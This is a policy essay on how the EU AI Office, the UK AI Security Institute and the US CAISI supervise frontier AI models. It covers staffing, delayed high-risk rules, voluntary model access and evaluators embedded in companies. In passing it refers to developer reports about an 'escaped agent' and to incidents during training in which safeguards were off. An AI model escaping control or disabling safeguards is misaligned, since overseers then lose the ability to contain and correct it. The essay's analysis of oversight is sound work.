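The team that supervises the most powerful models is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people in July. tportal's *Bruxelas povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* counted 37 officials, and the *New York Times* report relayed by Uuk gave about 40 in late September. A Commission official put the staff of the whole AI Office at around 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

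The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report Christoph cites. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter. To grow from 36 to 160 staff by the end of 2030, the Office would need a net gain of about 28 people each year.

Dagens PS attributes the slow hiring largely to rigid EU pay scales, which make it hard to match salaries at AI companies. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but tportal notes that he has no direct background in AI safety.

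A small team can do more than these numbers suggest. There are only a handful of frontier developers, the Office can hire outside experts for evaluations, and it doesn't have to repeat every test a developer runs. It can also concentrate on companies that haven't signed the code of practice.

But the team can't do everything at once. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Her concern is serious for the value-chain strategy because if the Office moves its few specialists to the agent incidents, it will have less time for a software company's complaint about poor documentation, which can affect hundreds of products.

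The Office may also need political support to use its powers. Most of the companies it supervises are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests. A developer could therefore find it more useful to lobby its own government than to argue with the AI Office.

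### How late standards delayed the high-risk rules

According to the European Commission, most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. The *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

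Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and companies might have had to comply before they knew how inspectors would interpret the rules. Christoph explains that under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have begun once the standards and the bodies that assess products were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for most uses. The final law set fixed dates instead, so companies know when to prepare, but the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

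The delay left model developers' duties in place. Developers of models released since August 2025 already have to comply, and WSGR reports that developers of older models generally have until August 2027. In the recruitment case, the company abroad has to document its model now, but the software company has another year before it must test its tool for bias under the Act.

The EU postponed its rules for AI in hiring, where the harm is well understood, and kept its rules for frontier developers, which is almost the reverse of the deferral strategy. It postponed the hiring rules because its institutions weren't ready, not because anyone doubted that recruitment software can discriminate. A value-chain law can therefore be delayed too, even when nobody needs more evidence about the risk.

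Supporters of the delay have a good argument, because small firms in particular need to know which test to run. Starting without standards would also have led authorities in different countries to different answers.

The argument is weaker for some duties, though. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell Ms Smith that software helped reject her, or to put a competent person in charge of the tool. The EU could have started these duties on time and postponed only those that depend on standards. Companies would have had to follow two timetables, but applicants would have gained some protection 16 months earlier.

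The EU brought a narrower rule into force quickly. The same amendments banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. The Commission was still accepting comments on draft guidelines when the ban began. Most people can recognise a "nudification" app without a standard, but competent engineers could disagree about whether a recruitment tool is accurate enough.

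### The British and American testing institutes

The deferral strategy depends on bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, studies how to make them safer, and advises the government. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, which made it much larger than the team in the EU's AI Office that supervises the same developers. The institute can recruit researchers by offering technical work on the newest models, while the AI Office also needs people to manage complaints, legal files and negotiations.

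The institute's access to models depends mostly on developers' agreement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recorded in 2024 that leading developers had committed to sharing their most powerful models with governments for testing. That commitment came out of the Bletchley Park summit, and no British law required it. Developers can therefore decide which version the institute receives, how long it has for testing and whether it can see the model without safeguards.

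The British government said in 2024 that its institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. The refusal to certify is sensible, because a clean result can mean the testers missed something, and developers would use a certificate as advertising. But the institute can't delay a release if it finds a danger and the developer disagrees. It can warn ministers, publish what it knows within the terms of its access, and test the product later as an ordinary customer. Ministers can try to persuade the company but can't compel it to open its model before release.

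The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that develops measurement methods and has little regulatory power. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it that year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and told it to focus on national security risks, voluntary agreements with developers and the evaluation of foreign AI systems.

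CAISI can't compel a developer to cooperate. If a company refuses, the centre can buy access to the released model, or download it if its weights are open, as it did when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Neither method reveals much about a closed model before release.

Other parts of the US government have stronger powers. Dagens PS reports that American export restrictions stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about its hacking abilities. A government can therefore restrict a model without an AI law, but export controls block foreign access and do little about domestic use. They can also shut out allied testers, which weakens the international cooperation that both institutes depend on.

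Britain's sector regulators would have to deal with cases like Ms Smith's, and they began with much less. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) noted that the government's AI principles gave the regulators no new enforcement powers, and that the equality regulator had published no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021. The government planned a central team to monitor risks across the economy and coordinate the regulators, but Roberts and colleagues found little detail about the team's resources.

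These regulators can still use existing law. The equality regulator, for example, understands discrimination better than a general AI office would, and it can publish advice without waiting for a new statute. But it needs enough technical staff to investigate a recruitment tool, and it may be unable to make a foreign developer explain the model the tool uses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

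In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and that Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

An evaluator embedded in the company could see much more than one who receives a finished model shortly before release. Several of the year's worst incidents happened during training or internal tests, when outside testers are not normally present. An embedded evaluator could read the logs, ask an engineer why a safeguard was off, and compare what happened with the company's report to the authorities.

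American bank regulators already do something similar, keeping teams of examiners at the largest banks to follow the business throughout the year. But these examiners work for the state and can demand records, and the bank can't send them home if it dislikes their findings. An AI evaluator whose access depends on a company's pledge has no such protection.

The pledges also let companies set important terms. A developer could choose a friendly evaluator, hide its most sensitive project or insist on approving anything the evaluator publishes. In METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, for example, the company redacted the most important evidence before publication. Working with a company's staff every day may also make an evaluator reluctant to criticise them or risk losing access.

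A law could address some of these problems by letting evaluators report serious dangers directly to a regulator and barring companies from removing them for it. California's governor has raised the idea of placing auditors inside frontier companies. Outside testing gives the EU a possible starting point too. Virkkunen told ECO that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them, but Article 55 requires only evaluation and adversarial testing. The detailed expectations about outside testers come from the voluntary code.

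### What both strategies need

Technical staff are the most obvious need that both strategies share. The same engineer could test a frontier model for hacking ability one month and help a national authority examine a recruitment tool the next. A government with only a few such engineers might get more from one team that serves several regulators than from one specialist in each office. But the team would need clear priorities, or urgent frontier tests would always displace reviews of recruitment tools.

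Both strategies also need secure access to models. An online interface is enough for many tests, but testers may need the weights, the source code or a version without safeguards to find out what a model can really do. Every government office that holds such material becomes a target for spies and thieves. Secure computers and staff with security clearances are expensive, so a small national authority may be better off sending its questions to a central laboratory than receiving the model.

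Both strategies also need incident data. The AI Office can use a developer's report about an escaped agent to judge whether the company broke its duties, and a testing institute can use the same report to decide which experiment to run next. A common reporting form would serve both purposes and help officials recognise when a developer, a customer and a journalist are describing the same event.

Only the value-chain strategy needs notified bodies, standards for many kinds of product, and national offices that can handle complaints from people like Ms Smith. These institutions take years to build, and even a very good testing team can't replace them. The AI Security Institute could discover that a model ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but another body would have to visit the employers using it and order them to stop.

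The deferral strategy specifically requires someone with the authority to declare that a trigger has been met and enough legal power to act on it. Britain's Commons committee wanted to separate this job from testing. That would help while developers give access voluntarily, because they may share less with a testing institute that can also block their products. But it would slow the response, since the regulator has to understand the institute's evidence before it can act. If Parliament gave the institute a legal right of access, there would be less reason to keep the two jobs separate.
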